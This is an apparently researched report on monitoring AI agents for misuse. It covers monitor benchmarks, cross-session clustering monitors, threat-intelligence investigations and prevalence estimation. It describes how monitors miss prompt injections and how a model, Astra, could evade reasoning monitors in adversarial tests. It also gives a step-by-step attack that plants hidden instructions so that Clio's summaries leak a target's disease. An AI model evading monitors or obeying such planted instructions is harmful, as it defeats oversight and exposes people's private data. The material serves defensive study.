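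Overlap has the opposite effect on harmful sessions. If both checks recognise the same obvious cases, the second model will confirm more than 81 of the 90 it receives, but it can't recover the ten that the first check missed. A service should measure the second model's false-positive rate on sessions the first check has flagged, because the rate on random traffic may be far lower.

Combining different kinds of check may reduce the overlap in their errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. They measured this on attempted attacks, so the result mainly shows that a probe and a text classifier are less likely than two text classifiers to miss the same harmful exchanges, and doesn't show whether they wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

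In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the system would have refused about 0.9% of the exchanges that the probe escalated, which is a rough check on the 1% figure. However, that probe escalated 5.5% of all traffic, 55 times the share in this example, so many of those exchanges were probably easy to clear. The refusals would have been about 0.05% of all traffic, which would still mean 5,000 refusals in 10 million exchanges, compared with about 100 false alarms in the example.

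A rate per exchange also understates the problem for agents. If a session has 40 exchanges and each has a 0.05% chance of a mistaken refusal, the chance of at least one is about 2%. That would interrupt about 200,000 of the 10 million sessions. The number would be lower if mistakes cluster in a few sessions, but a service should still set its limits per session. It also needs to correct for these errors before using the number of flags to estimate the number of harmful sessions.

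### Testing monitors on whole agent sessions

Unlike the weapons classifiers, which judge text, an agent monitor has to judge actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated agent traces. The benchmark has two tracks.

In the decomposition track, a user works towards a harmful goal through a series of requests that each look harmless. The injection track builds on AgentDojo, an existing test of prompt injection. Both tracks also include harmless traces. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools' responses. Each attack takes place within a single trace, so the benchmark doesn't cover misuse spread over several accounts.

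Most tests of monitors measure only whether the monitor flagged a harmful trace, but Pramod and colleagues also measured when it did. They defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message trace, an agent helps to steal employees' passwords. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls within the window.

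The table shows four of the set-ups with Gemma 4 as the monitor. "Flagged" means flagged at any point in the trace, and "in time" means flagged within the harm window. Each figure is the monitor's best result while flagging no more than 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: flagged | Decomposition: in time | Injection: flagged | Injection: in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
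| Reads and judges only the latest action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads the conversation, judges its overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Reads the conversation, judges the latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then judges those | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The second monitor did best at flagging decomposition attacks but barely beat chance on injections. Pramod and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.96 for decomposition and 0.52 for injection, where AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful trace above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. Every trace in the injection track contains a malicious instruction, even when the agent ignores it, and a monitor that judges the whole conversation reacts to the instruction either way. When the researchers had the monitor read the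 same conversation but judge the agent's latest action, its AUC on injections rose to 0.985.

Browsing agents may come across many prompt injections without obeying them. A monitor that reacts to the web page instead of the agent's action would interrupt every session in which this happens.

Ready-made safety classifiers had a similar weakness. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, flagged 83% of the harmful traces in the main decomposition set but only 49% of those in the injection track. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, flagged 69% and 24%. Neither has a category for an agent following an injection. Giving Llama Guard the benchmark's list of rules raised its detection rate on the injection track only to 52%. An app maker that relies on such a classifier could miss at least half of successful injections.

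Using a smaller general-purpose model as the monitor saves money but makes monitoring less reliable. When the monitor's task was to read the conversation and judge the latest action, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model flagged 94% of injections in time, while the 2-billion-parameter version flagged 26%.

Rereading the whole conversation at each new message also takes more compute. Over 72 equally long messages, a monitor that does this processes about 36 times as much text as one that reads each message once. Scoring only the agent's messages reduces the difference, and storing the model's computations for text it has already read can too.

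### Flagging in time

The best monitor flagged 95% of injections at the right time, but only about half of the decomposition attacks. In the decomposition track, monitors were rarely late, and most flags outside the harm window came before it opened.

Some of those early flags may be useful. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or looking up a private person. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label marking the start of the window was slightly late, and only one was a plain mistake. The monitor that judges overall intent also scored lower because it often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only its flags on the agent's messages, its in-time score rose from 16.6% to 41%.

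When a session is flagged early, the service may not yet be able to tell whether it is harmful. An email asking staff to confirm their details, for example, might be a phishing attempt or a company's own security exercise. Ending the session at that point would stop some legitimate work, while waiting would allow some harm. The service could keep the session running and require confirmation before the agent sends anything.

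The median harm window is ten messages in the decomposition track but two in the injection track, typically the agent's statement of what it will do and the tool call itself. A monitor that runs every few minutes would usually catch an injection only after the money or data was gone.

Monitors also flagged many sessions in which the agent refused to cause harm. The researchers replaced the first harmful step in harmful traces with a refusal. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's action still flagged 28–48% of these sessions because of something earlier in the conversation. Monitors that judged overall intent flagged 82–99%, and most gave the refusal message a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10. On a consumer service, those flags would send users to human review after the agent had declined to help.

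The scores in the table may also be slightly too high. The researchers chose each threshold using the same harmless traces on which they measured false positives. When they set thresholds on separate traces, the in-time scores for decomposition fell by about 12 percentage points on average. AI models also labelled where harm began in that track, and two models picked the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 traces they both labelled.

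### Why a 10% false-positive rate is unusable

At 10 million sessions a day, a monitor with a 10% false-positive rate would raise about a million false alarms daily. If 100 of those sessions were harmful and the monitor caught 95, it would raise more than 10,000 false alarms for each harmful session it caught.

Pramod and colleagues used a 10% limit on false positives because most of their monitors had a workable threshold at that level. The monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10, so if one gives a 10 to 5% of harmless traces, no threshold can bring its false-positive rate below 5% unless it flags nothing. At a limit of 2%, which would still mean 200,000 false alarms a day, five of the six main combinations of monitor and track had no workable threshold with Gemma 4.

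A rate like this can be acceptable in a cascade's first check, which uses little compute; Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic. But the benchmark's monitors are mostly full language models processing long conversations, and a cascade would normally use such models only in its second stage. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating their AUC figures as evidence that the monitors are ready for real traffic. Better action monitors will need scores that separate the most suspicious harmless sessions from harmful ones, and tests with far more harmless traces. The injection track measures false positives on 853 harmless traces, so a single false positive adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

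### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can reveal a plan early and help explain an ambiguous action. For example, if an agent is about to forward an itinerary, its reasoning may show whether the instruction came from the user or from a web page.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring this reasoning helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

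In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the method had become less reliable with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. Monitorability is the extent to which a model's written reasoning contains evidence of its misbehaviour. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at most output lengths.

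*Astra is hard to monitor* describes how OpenAI tested Astra under normal conditions and under adversarial ones that gave the model an incentive to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It added that this finding came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that the risk might be mostly limited to tasks requiring less reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

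For consumer agents, the decline in OpenAI's standard tests is probably more relevant than the adversarial results, because an agent that misunderstands a request or follows an injection usually hasn't been told to hide its reasoning. But if the reasoning leaves out more of what the model is doing, it will be less useful to a monitor even without any attempt at deception. A service can still raise a session's score when the reasoning looks suspicious, but it shouldn't lower the score of a suspicious payment or deletion because the reasoning looks innocent.

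Future models may write down even less. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more computation without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune they were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might take the design further until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

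## Linking evidence across sessions and accounts

Someone can spread a harmful project over many sessions and accounts that each look harmless. A monitor that scores one session at a time can miss the project even if it scores every session correctly. To find it, a service has to compare sessions, and do so fast enough to refuse the next request.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links evidence across sessions and accounts. The monitor keeps a memory of earlier sessions ("stateful") and updates it with every request ("online").

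### How the monitor works

Each new request goes through five steps:

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each running cluster, a group of earlier requests on similar matters, and adds the request to the nearest one.
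4. **Store.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious entries, without duplicates and sorted by score.
5. **Escalate.** If the cluster's combined evidence passes a threshold, a second language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and allows or refuses it. The second model also steps in when a request scores high on its own but not high enough for an outright refusal.

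The assignment rule is:

j* = arg max e · cⱼ, for j = 1, …, M

Here e is the request's embedding, cⱼ is the centre of cluster j, and M is the number of clusters. The dot product e · cⱼ is higher when the embedding and the centre are more alike. If the highest value is at or above a set threshold, the request joins the cluster with that value, j*, and the system updates the cluster's centre. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.

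The system adds up a cluster's k highest suspicion scores. It triggers a review only if the sum passes a threshold and each of those k scores is above a minimum. Several moderately suspicious sessions can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone.

The cost of handling one request is:

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

O(…) means the amount of computation grows in proportion to what is in the brackets. The first term is the computation for the ordinary monitor's score, which the formula treats as fixed. The second is for comparing an embedding of length d with M cluster centres and sorting the results. C is the computation for calling the second model, and q is 1 if the system calls it and 0 if it doesn't.

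Grouping stored sessions into clusters reduces the work of checking a new request, because the system compares the request with the centre of each cluster instead of with every session. If a service had a million stored sessions in 5,000 clusters, this would take 1/200 as much work. Regrouping all the sessions for each request would take far more, since that work grows with the square of the number of sessions. Anthropic's Clio, which also finds coordinated accounts, groups conversations periodically, an approach Brown and colleagues consider too slow and expensive for live monitoring.

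The largest cost in practice may be the fixed cost of scoring every request. The tests used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, to do this. A consumer service would probably want a probe instead, but the tests don't show how well the clusters would work with a probe's scores.

### An example with five accounts

In this invented example, a request joins a cluster if its similarity to the cluster's centre is at least 0.80. Only scores of 0.40 or more count as evidence, and the second model runs when a cluster's three highest scores total more than 1.50.

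| Account | Request to the agent | Score | Similarity to nearest cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text 40 people about an unpaid parcel fee | 0.45 | 0.31 | Starts a new cluster, total 0.45 |
| B | Book a table for a birthday | 0.02 | 0.88 | Joins a cluster about restaurants |
| C | Text 60 people about an unpaid parcel fee | 0.55 | 0.91 | Joins A's cluster, total 1.00 |
| D | Check whether a text about a parcel fee is genuine | 0.10 | 0.84 | Joins A's cluster, but the score is too low to count |
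| E | Text 50 people about an unpaid parcel fee | 0.60 | 0.93 | Joins A's cluster, total 1.60, so the second model reads the entries from A, C and E |

A monitor that flagged single sessions at 0.70 would have let all five through. Here, the second model can refuse E's request, but the texts from A and C have already gone out, because the system decides only on the current request.

D is probably a target of the scam but is now in the same cluster as the people running it. Three employees of a real courier company could also have produced the entries from A, C and E, and the second model might not be able to determine from the text whether the fee was genuine.

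### Tests on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding attacks in simulated traffic. The attacks were practice hacking puzzles, each spread over several sessions. The monitor's rules banned these puzzles for the test, but the researchers don't argue that a real service should ban them. The harmless traffic came from existing collections of coding-agent and web-chat sessions, with either 10 or 100 harmless sessions for each harmful one (for example, 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful). The researchers used 50 attacks and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic.

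They compared the stateful monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but looked at one session at a time:

| Harmless sessions per harmful session | Stateful monitor: recall | Stateful monitor: harmless sessions refused | Standard monitor: recall | Standard monitor: harmless sessions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100, stricter limit on false positives | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |
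| 100, looser limit on false positives | 85.0% | 4.30% | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Recall here is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. An attack therefore counts as caught even if the monitor refused only the last step.

The stateful monitor also caught attacks earlier. With 100 harmless sessions for each harmful one, the paper's measure of detection time was 37.2 harmful steps for the standard monitor and 25.4 for the stateful one, a drop of roughly 30%. Part of this improvement comes from catching more attacks, because the measure counts a missed attack at its full length and the standard monitor's recall was only 68.3%.

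The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, which needed only a score and a comparison with the cluster centres. The rest had to wait for the second model.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because the comparisons at the two ratios use different false-positive rates, but it does show that the task gets harder. At 10 to 1, the stateful monitor reached 87.2% recall while refusing 3.09% of harmless sessions, but at 100 to 1 it reached only 85.0% while refusing 4.30%. One likely reason is that more harmless sessions end up in each cluster, and some look suspicious enough to count as evidence.

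Consumer traffic would be much harder still, because the earlier example of 10 million sessions a day had about 100,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one, 1,000 times the highest ratio in these tests. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean wrongly refusing a request in about 147,000 harmless sessions a day. Even the test with 27,200 harmless sessions would have about 400 mistaken refusals, more than the number of harmful sessions. At this error rate, a service could use the clusters to choose sessions for closer checks but couldn't use them to refuse requests automatically.

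Six people with full access to the monitor's workings also spent two months trying to defeat it, making more than 100,000 attempts. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) as well, because people reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

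### Investigation by threat-intelligence staff

AI companies also employ investigators who link accounts by hand. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes its Threat Intelligence team's work on GTG-1002, a group that used Claude Code for espionage. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people or organisations it has seen abusing AI. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published its findings on 13 November.

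The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the intrusion work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Brown and colleagues cite the case to show why their monitor is needed, because Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

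Investigations can be too slow to prevent harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a breach that took hours from first access to bulk data theft. In another breach, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An online monitor could in principle interrupt such attacks, but an investigation that began the next day could only limit further damage.

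Investigators can use evidence that isn't in the text of a request. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. Each group appeared to use its own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to the same operation. A system that groups requests by similarity might have put the groups in separate clusters.

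OpenAI has linked accounts through their activity on other sites. In one case, it was examining two clusters of accounts involved in covert propaganda. X accounts in one cluster had reposted a post written by a ChatGPT account in the other. Accounts from both clusters had also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. The X accounts that quoted it were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. New accounts with few followers are common, so none of this would mean much on its own. OpenAI also checked that every account quoting the post appeared inauthentic.

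Operators sometimes describe their own work to the model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* mentions accounts that asked ChatGPT to write and edit their work reports. OpenAI found similar reports in a Russian operation it disclosed in October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Russian operation's reports weren't entirely reliable, because the operators had also asked the model to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

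Google can also start an investigation with evidence from victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines information from Gemini with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's security business that helps organisations respond to intrusions. The report describes the first attacker Google had found using a zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown software flaw) that Google believed was developed with help from AI. A later edition covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini.

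Company reports don't show how much misuse investigators miss. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It also analysed 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it had already caught and banned all of them.

Outsiders often can't check the findings either. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts the October operations had used or who was ultimately behind them, CNA reports. In September 2026, OpenAI linked part of another campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this link.

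### Identity checks, stored data and shared signals

The stateful monitor groups requests by content, so it can work even if every account has a false name. Identity information helps determine whether similar sessions come from the same operator. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of operators. For example, the six people who tested Brown and colleagues' monitor used 1,159 user IDs.

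Even basic sign-up details can help link an account to other evidence. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind one ChatGPT account matched an address reportedly used to send phishing messages. A service can also try to keep banned users out at sign-up. OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam network in Cambodia and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

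Requiring a phone number, payment card or identity document would make it more expensive to create many accounts. It would also exclude some people without documents and discourage others with good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone seeking help because their partner is abusive. A service could reduce these harms by asking for stronger proof only before riskier actions, such as messaging hundreds of strangers.

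Identity checks don't help when someone takes over a legitimate account. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, attackers used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A check at sign-up would have identified the company that owned the key. For agents in third-party apps, the app maker would have to run the checks or pass on a code for each user.

Linking also requires stored data, since a service can't compare a new request with sessions it has deleted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes activity that began in the first week of July. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, in this case without permission. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, so logs of the earliest requests would have expired by early August unless the company had already set them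 aside for an investigation.

Keeping data longer doesn't always make a monitor more accurate. In an early version of Brown and colleagues' monitor, ambiguous entries stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false positives. A service could let weak evidence expire after a few days and keep stronger evidence longer.

Any one company sees only part of some operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models. Companies can help one another by exchanging indicators of compromise, such as email addresses and web domains associated with an attack. OpenAI shares indicators from distillation campaigns with other AI providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic shares intelligence from its misuse cases with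 authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

Distillation gives companies an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because it lets competitors copy their products. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes joint work by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Scams against the public don't threaten companies' products in the same way, so companies may put less effort into sharing signals about scams.

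Evidence sharing also has to include organizations other than AI companies. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of one propaganda network, part of the network kept posting on X, where the news site Philstar.com independently found it.

### Privacy and innocent users

The privacy objection to linking is that it compares every user's requests with those of strangers, even when the user has done nothing suspicious. The second model may then read excerpts from several people's sessions at once. A company or government could also use the same clusters to find people who are organising a protest or seeking an abortion. Some people clearly want such tools, since Anthropic's 2026 report includes users who built systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

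The design can reduce the intrusion. Only a small share of requests reaches Brown and colleagues' second model, which receives session identifiers, suspicion scores and excerpts, and doesn't need names. A service could also delete the text of low-scoring requests and keep only their contribution to the cluster's centre.

Linking sessions may also mean fewer refusals for innocent users if a service is determined to catch most attacks. In the tests with 100 harmless sessions for each harmful one, the standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% of harmless sessions to catch 85% of attacks, while the stateful monitor, which compares sessions, refused 4.30%.

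But the remaining mistakes may mostly affect particular groups. The second model is told to treat repeated harmful steps across sessions as strong evidence of misuse, though its instructions include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive security work. Thirty students doing the same security exercise could produce this kind of repetition. The tests don't show how often that would happen, because their harmless traffic came from general coding and web sessions.

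Mistakes are more serious when a company closes accounts in groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a prompt asking for expert data analysis that looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The account of an analyst who copied a similar prompt from a website could resemble one of these.

Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could also reach. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes combining classifiers with investigations into coordinated attempts, and Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. If it acted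 against 10,000 accounts in a week and 1% were innocent, 100 people would be wrongly affected. Sharing indicators with other providers could then lead them to make the same mistake.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), warned that once OpenAI exposes one account in a network, the linked accounts and their data will be lost too. To avoid punishing people by association, a service could use a cluster to decide which accounts to review, and require separate evidence against each account before closing it. In the parcel example, that would protect D, whose only connection to the scam was asking about it.

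Even an accurate link doesn't prove intent. The Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October had hired people in Latin America to conduct interviews and write reports for a fake research centre. OpenAI believed these workers didn't know who they were working for. If any of them had used ChatGPT for that work, a monitor could have correctly linked them to the operation without showing that they had knowingly done anything wrong.

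## Estimating how common a harm is without reading everyone's conversations

A count of alerts can't show how common a harm is. The count rises when traffic grows, when engineers lower the alert threshold, or when a new monitor catches cases the old one missed, even if the harm is no more frequent. When the harm is rare, most of the alerts may be false. To estimate prevalence, the share of all sessions or users affected, a service has to correct for the monitor's mistakes.

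### Correcting for a monitor's mistakes

The correction uses specificity, the share of harmless sessions that a monitor correctly leaves alone, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The sessions a monitor flags are a mixture of harmful ones it recognised and harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives:

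prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a monitor flags 0.30% of sessions, with 80% recall and 99.8% specificity. The estimated share of harmful sessions is 0.0010 / 0.798, or about 0.125%. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, that would mean 30,000 alerts and about 12,500 harmful sessions. The monitor would catch roughly 10,000 of the harmful sessions, and the other 20,000 alerts would be false.

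The estimate depends heavily on specificity and much less on recall:

| Recall | Specificity | Estimated prevalence when 0.30% of sessions are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.250% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 0.125% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 0.167% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 0.111% |

At 99.7% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every alert, so the alerts would provide no evidence of harm, though some could still have occurred. If the formula gives a negative number, either the error rates are wrong or the sample had unusually few false alarms by chance.

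Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelled data. If a monitor flags 20 of 10,000 sessions that reviewers judged harmless, its specificity is 99.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 99.69% to 99.88%. The prevalence estimate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.22%. With 100,000 harmless sessions and the same error rate, the range narrows to about 0.09–0.16%.

The labelled sessions also have to resemble current traffic. Google's probe for cyber attacks, for example, was far more likely to flag harmless security questions than ordinary coding requests. If more security professionals joined a service, the probe's specificity would fall, and the uncorrected alert count would rise even if there were no more attacks than before.

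A service can instead ask reviewers to label a random sample of flagged sessions and another of unflagged ones. The flagged sample gives an estimate of the monitor's precision from fairly few labels. The unflagged sample is meant to show how much harm the monitor misses, but reviewers may read thousands of these sessions without finding any.

Harm may still occur even if reviewers find none in a random sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n random sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore uses 3/n as the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. With no cases in 30,000 sessions, the limit is 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 harmful sessions a day on a service with 10 million sessions a day. If reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful sessions, the limit rises to 1 in 8,000.

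Showing that a harm occurs in no more than 1 in 100,000 sessions would require checking 300,000 sessions without finding a case. At ten minutes per session, human reviewers would need 50,000 hours and would see a lot of private material. AI companies therefore use language models to do most of the reading.

### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into summaries that staff can study without opening the conversations themselves. Unlike the live monitor in the previous section, it works on a stored sample, in four main stages:

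1. **Extraction.** A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. **Clustering.** Another model converts the answers into embeddings, and an algorithm called k-means groups similar ones. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
3. **Summary.** A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private information.
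4. **Privacy audit.** A model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information.

Clio then arranges the remaining clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad topic such as "writing assistance" and work down to narrower ones. Tamkin and colleagues priced an example run of 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, all on known topics. Clio reconstructed the topic categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters.

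The accuracy test is weak evidence of how accurately harm can be identified, because recognising that a conversation is about tax is easier than judging whether the advice was reckless. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the accuracy figures for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which the original paper didn't validate.

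Clio has helped find abuse that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic discovered a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke its rules individually, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. They also found accounts that used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

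Privacy protection is weaker in these safety investigations because Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic doesn't take automated action based only on a cluster.

Clio can also show where a monitor's errors are concentrated. The researchers had a model rate conversations for signs of concerning behaviour, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers with security-related questions and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the comparison treats the model's ratings as correct,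 so it would miss any mistake the model and the classifiers share.

After Anthropic released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it also used Clio to look for unexpected problems. The company refined its safeguards and acted against some accounts as a result, but Tamkin and colleagues don't give a rate of harm.

Clio is poorly suited to measuring rare harms. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three. That is too few to form a cluster, and if they did form one, Clio would remove it for being below the minimum cluster size.

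### Later systems and outside researchers

Other companies have since built similar tools. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that Microsoft clusters summaries of health conversations with Copilot, and that Google's ATLAS assigns conversations to categories after removing personal details. OpenAI also removes personal details, then applies five classifiers with fixed lists of labels and publishes only results aggregated over 100 users.

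Fixed labels are better for measuring prevalence than clusters that a model creates as it goes. Two Clio runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a change in a cluster's size may be random. Cluster descriptions can also be exaggerated, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary legal guidance becoming "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there isn't one. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with set categories to measure prevalence, and clusters to understand what each category contains.

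In 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it for their own studies. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May (Anthropic, 2026). The Stanford group found that more than half of the Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. This suggests that mistakes would often matter, but it doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

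The researchers chose their questions but never saw the Claude conversations, which Anthropic acknowledges makes mistakes hard to catch. They tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat has more casual and creative use. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had made them misleading.

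Anthropic also reviewed the results before releasing them. It altered or removed clusters that covered about 3–4% of the conversations in each study, including descriptions of how users got around its safeguards.

### Private details in summaries

Summaries of conversations can leak private details even when nobody outside the company sees the conversations themselves. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this by planting canaries, made-up identifying strings such as email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. Of the clusters these conversations were grouped into, 52 contained canaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of those clusters. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, but in real data a single email address could identify someone.

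Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically removed text that looked like contact details. No canaries leaked, although the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The removal rules included the canaries' own patterns, so this was an easier test than a real service would face. The rules wouldn't catch a description such as "the only vet in a small town". The earlier high leak rate doesn't apply directly to Clio, whose model writes a description instead of quoting users.

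Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make Clio's models reveal something on purpose. They built a local copy of Clio and added artificial medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a conversation that matches the known details, so that Clio is likely to put it in the same cluster as the target's.
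2. The text also contains hidden instructions. They tell the extraction model to copy the text unchanged and the summary model to include the disease.
3. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. The target's conversation is the fiftieth, so Clio keeps the cluster.
4. The attacker searches the published summaries for the known details and reads off the disease.

The researchers tried this on 100 targets with Clio running on four model families. An attacker who guessed from the known details alone was right 22% of the time.

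| Models running Clio | Correct, using a text search and guessing if it failed | Correct, using a language model to read the summaries | Named a disease without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% |

The last column is the most worrying. When the attacker named a disease only after finding it in a matching summary, the answer was right in every case with Gemma, Llama and Claude, and in 98.4% of cases with Qwen.

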